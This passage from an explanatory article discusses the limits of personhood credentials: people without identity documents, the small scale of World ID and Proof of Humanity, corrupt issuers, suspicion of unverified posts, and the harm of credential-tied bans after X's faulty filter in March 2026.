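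Others can't enrol easily. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Credentials that don't depend on government papers might help them, but the projects issuing these were still small in 2024. World ID's project, then called Worldcoin, announced 6 million sign-ups that July, and its rival Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022. Worldcoin was also linked to a cryptocurrency, which Adler and colleagues say can complicate the financial relationship between issuers and users. Some governments restricted its data collection, and some of them later lifted the restrictions.

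A corrupt issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist and sell them or use them itself. The privacy protections would make this harder to notice, because sites can't see who is behind a credential. The paper recommends outside audits, so people who don't want to rely on trust among strangers would have to trust auditors instead.

Verification also doesn't end the platform discount. Once many accounts on a site have credentials, readers may reasonably wonder why the others don't, and Adler and colleagues expect some people to dismiss unverified posts as disinformation. The discount would then fall mainly on people who can't enrol or don't want to, including some dissidents.

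Mistakes would also do more harm. When X's faulty filter suspended real people in March 2026, they could try opening new accounts. If X had tied its bans to personhood credentials, the same 12-hour bug could have shut them out of the platform until somebody at X read their appeals.
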